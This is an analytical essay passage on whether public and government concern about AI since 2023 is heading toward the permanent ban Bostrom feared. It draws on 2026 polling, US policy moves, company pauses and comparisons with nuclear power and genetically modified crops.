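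In a November interview with a16z, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, he supported temporary pauses for safety but feared they could become permanent. In 2023 he had expected a lasting ban to come from stigma and herd behaviour. By 2026 he also thought it could begin with the kind of pause he supports.

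## Whether concern about AI has overshot since 2023

In 2023 Bostrom said that a few more years of change like the previous year's would bring the world close to a permanent ban on AI. Three years have now passed. His projection assumed that public worry, stigma, restrictive law and a lasting ban would arrive together. But people can worry about AI and still praise it, governments can restrict it without banning it, and a ban can be temporary. American polls can test only part of the projection, since a permanent ban would require China and the rest of the world to join.

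### Public worry

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports several years of answers to a question about whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited. By early August 2023, the figure was 52%. It then stayed within two points of that level and was 52% again in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults.

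On this measure, the jump that alarmed Bostrom was real but had stopped by the time he described it. However, someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become far more worried since then without changing their answer. Answers to other questions have changed more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year.

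Fear that AI will end humanity, the fear Bostrom did most to popularize, followed a similar path. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, ten days after UnHerd posted its video, YouGov put the figure at 43%. MarketingProfs reports that it had dropped to 36% a year later, and YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Some of these swings may be noise, since the later samples were only about 1,100 people, but there is no upward trend between 2023 and mid-2025.

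Much of the evidence for a backlash in 2026 comes from a different question, about speed. The most striking result is from a May poll on the pace of AI development that YouGov (2026) conducted for The Economist. YouGov asked again three weeks later, but about how quickly AI is advancing. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) used similar wording in a Pew survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026*. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press, on whether AI technology in the United States is developing too quickly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a Fox News poll of voters. The last column of the table excludes respondents who chose none of the three answers.

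| Date in 2026 | Source | People asked | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, of those who chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | RealClearPolling | US voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| 17–23 February | Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | US adults | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | US adults | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
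| 24–28 September | Labow | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The drop from 71% to 65% in three weeks disappears when undecided respondents are excluded, so it isn't evidence of a change of mind. The polls also show no clear rise over the year. AP-NORC did its interviews after leaders of AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), but its result was no higher than most of the others.

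In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it. Eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll favoured careful development, and the rest favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The result closest to Bostrom's fear is in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), which reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which Bostrom thinks every great future requires. But someone can oppose companies building it now without wanting a permanent ban.

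### What people object to

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A remarkable 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, though that was the lowest figure among the risks that ABC reported.

Worry about jobs has grown. Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Fewer people worry about their own jobs, but their share has also grown. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 24% in May 2023.

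Complaints about AI's electricity use are newer. In one poll covered by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. In March, according to Fortune (2026), 71% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

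When YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026, 79% of respondents were concerned about its effects on children's development and 84% about misinformation. In June 2025, YouGov found that half of Americans had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, up from 43% in March 2025.

These complaints call for different laws. Someone worried about electricity bills may want technology companies to pay for their own power. Age limits on chatbots would address some of the fears about children, and labels on generated videos would address some of the fears about misinformation. A government could do all of this without stopping a company from training a superintelligence. Fear of extinction is a reason to stop that training, and fear of mass unemployment might be, but the other complaints mostly aren't.

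Data centres are the main exception, because blocking them limits computing power whatever the motive. Dozens of local governments have passed temporary bans, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Bostrom's image of a wrecking ball fits best here, since many of the same buildings also run ordinary online services. But the movement seems to owe little to warnings about superintelligence. Alexander (2026), in *American opposition to AI grows*, cites a Democratic pollster who called it "bottom up" and says his own state representative learned about the issue from angry residents. A local ban may also just send the developer to another county, which would fit Rob Miles's prediction of a dramatic measure that does little about the main danger.

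### Whether people can still praise AI

In October 2026, the United States was nowhere near the stigma against AI that Bostrom had feared. In ABC News' poll that month, 42% of respondents said AI was good for society and 50% said it was good for them personally. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation.

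Use of AI has grown alongside worry about it. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Gottfried and colleagues changed the question slightly between the two surveys. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. This growth doesn't rule out stigma, since people may use AI privately but be unwilling to defend it in public, but it does make an effective taboo harder to maintain. Investors don't seem to expect such a taboo. Bloomberg Government put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $650 billion.

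There are two better reasons to take the fear seriously. First, critics of AI feel more strongly than its supporters. In ABC News' poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and only 2% called it extremely good. Second, young adults have soured on AI faster than any other age group. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 30% in 2023. If they still think so as they age, hostility to AI could last much longer than a moral panic usually does. But in May YouGov found that adults under 30 were more optimistic about AI's long-term effects than any other age group.

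### What governments did

Policymakers did not keep moving in the direction Bostrom had extrapolated, and the US government's actions since 2025 show little sign of runaway fear of AI. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order that Bostrom had mentioned to UnHerd. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), the administration also issued an order that month to remove barriers to AI development, released an "AI Action Plan" in July, and tried in December to stop the states from regulating AI, after Congress had refused to pass a law doing so. In February 2026 it banned Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from government contracts because Anthropic would not let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

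Outside government, demands for a ban became more explicit. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. In October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely.

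The proposal includes conditions for lifting the ban, so it does not call for a permanent one. Bostrom could reply that the conditions might never be met. If Barnett is right about how hard it is to prove an AI safe, scientists might not agree for decades that one is, and a public used to the ban might see no reason to end it. Whether the ban becomes permanent therefore depends on whether safety research makes progress in the meantime, and on who decides when that progress is enough.

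American policy became more cautious in 2026, though unevenly. Dispatches reports that Trump signed an order in June that requires a 30-day security analysis before companies release the most powerful models. But in September he opposed a slowdown, fearing that China would gain an advantage, and ABC News reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow.

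None of the three bills is law. No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China forbids companies to develop advanced AI, though the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses, such as social scoring, and requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the models' risks. Even if Congress passed all three bills, what Bostrom feared would happen only if officials used their new powers very aggressively for a very long time and other countries did the same.

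Companies' pauses have been small so far. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in response that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay. Progress elsewhere has sped up. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the prediction errors of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

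One year's change in attitudes toward AI has been a poor guide to the next. Someone extrapolating in 2023 would have expected a ban, and someone doing the same in 2025 would have expected almost no regulation. Anyone extrapolating from the autumn of 2026 might again expect a ban within a few years.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

The two usual examples of technologies held back by fear both show that stigma can cause long delays, though neither technology was frozen permanently. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. In the United States, nobody began building a new power reactor between 1978 and 2013. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

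Fear was only part of the reason. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. Fear and cost are hard to separate, though, since safety rules also made reactors more expensive. Other countries carried on with nuclear power. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it, and China has more reactors under construction than any other country. The world's reactors produced more electricity in 2024 than in any previous year, though their share of total electricity production had shrunk.

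American support for nuclear power also recovered, returning to 61% in Gallup's polls by 2025 after falling to 44% in 2016. Technology companies now want the electricity for AI, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. But this recovery can't make up for the decades in which countries didn't build nuclear plants. Many of those plants would have replaced coal, whose smoke kills people every year.

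Genetically modified crops spread much faster. Farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996, and by 2019 were growing them on about 190 million hectares in 29 countries, more than a tenth of the world's cropland. In the United States they account for over 90% of maize, soybeans and cotton. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, although they feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soy.

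Public opinion of genetically modified foods has barely recovered. In a Pew survey of 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% thought them unsafe to eat and 13% thought them safe. The stigma also reached places that had more to gain from them than Europe did. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which they had modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. The Philippines became the first country to approve growing it commercially in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

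A country can give up nuclear power or genetically modified maize at moderate cost, because gas plants also make electricity and ordinary maize is also food. Nothing else does what superintelligence might do, so a country that refused to build it would have more to lose if a rival went ahead. Shoppers also saw little benefit from modified maize, whereas half of American adults now use chatbots. These differences make a lasting worldwide taboo on AI less likely than the two examples suggest.

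AI also differs from reactors and maize in ways that could make a lasting ban more likely. Farmers can save seed, but the most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, so a few cooperating governments could restrict the supply for as long as AI requires large amounts of computing power. An AI disaster could also frighten people far more than Three Mile Island did. Neither example tests the mechanism that Bostrom thought would make a ban permanent, since no government has been able to use reactors or maize to silence the people who wanted more of them.
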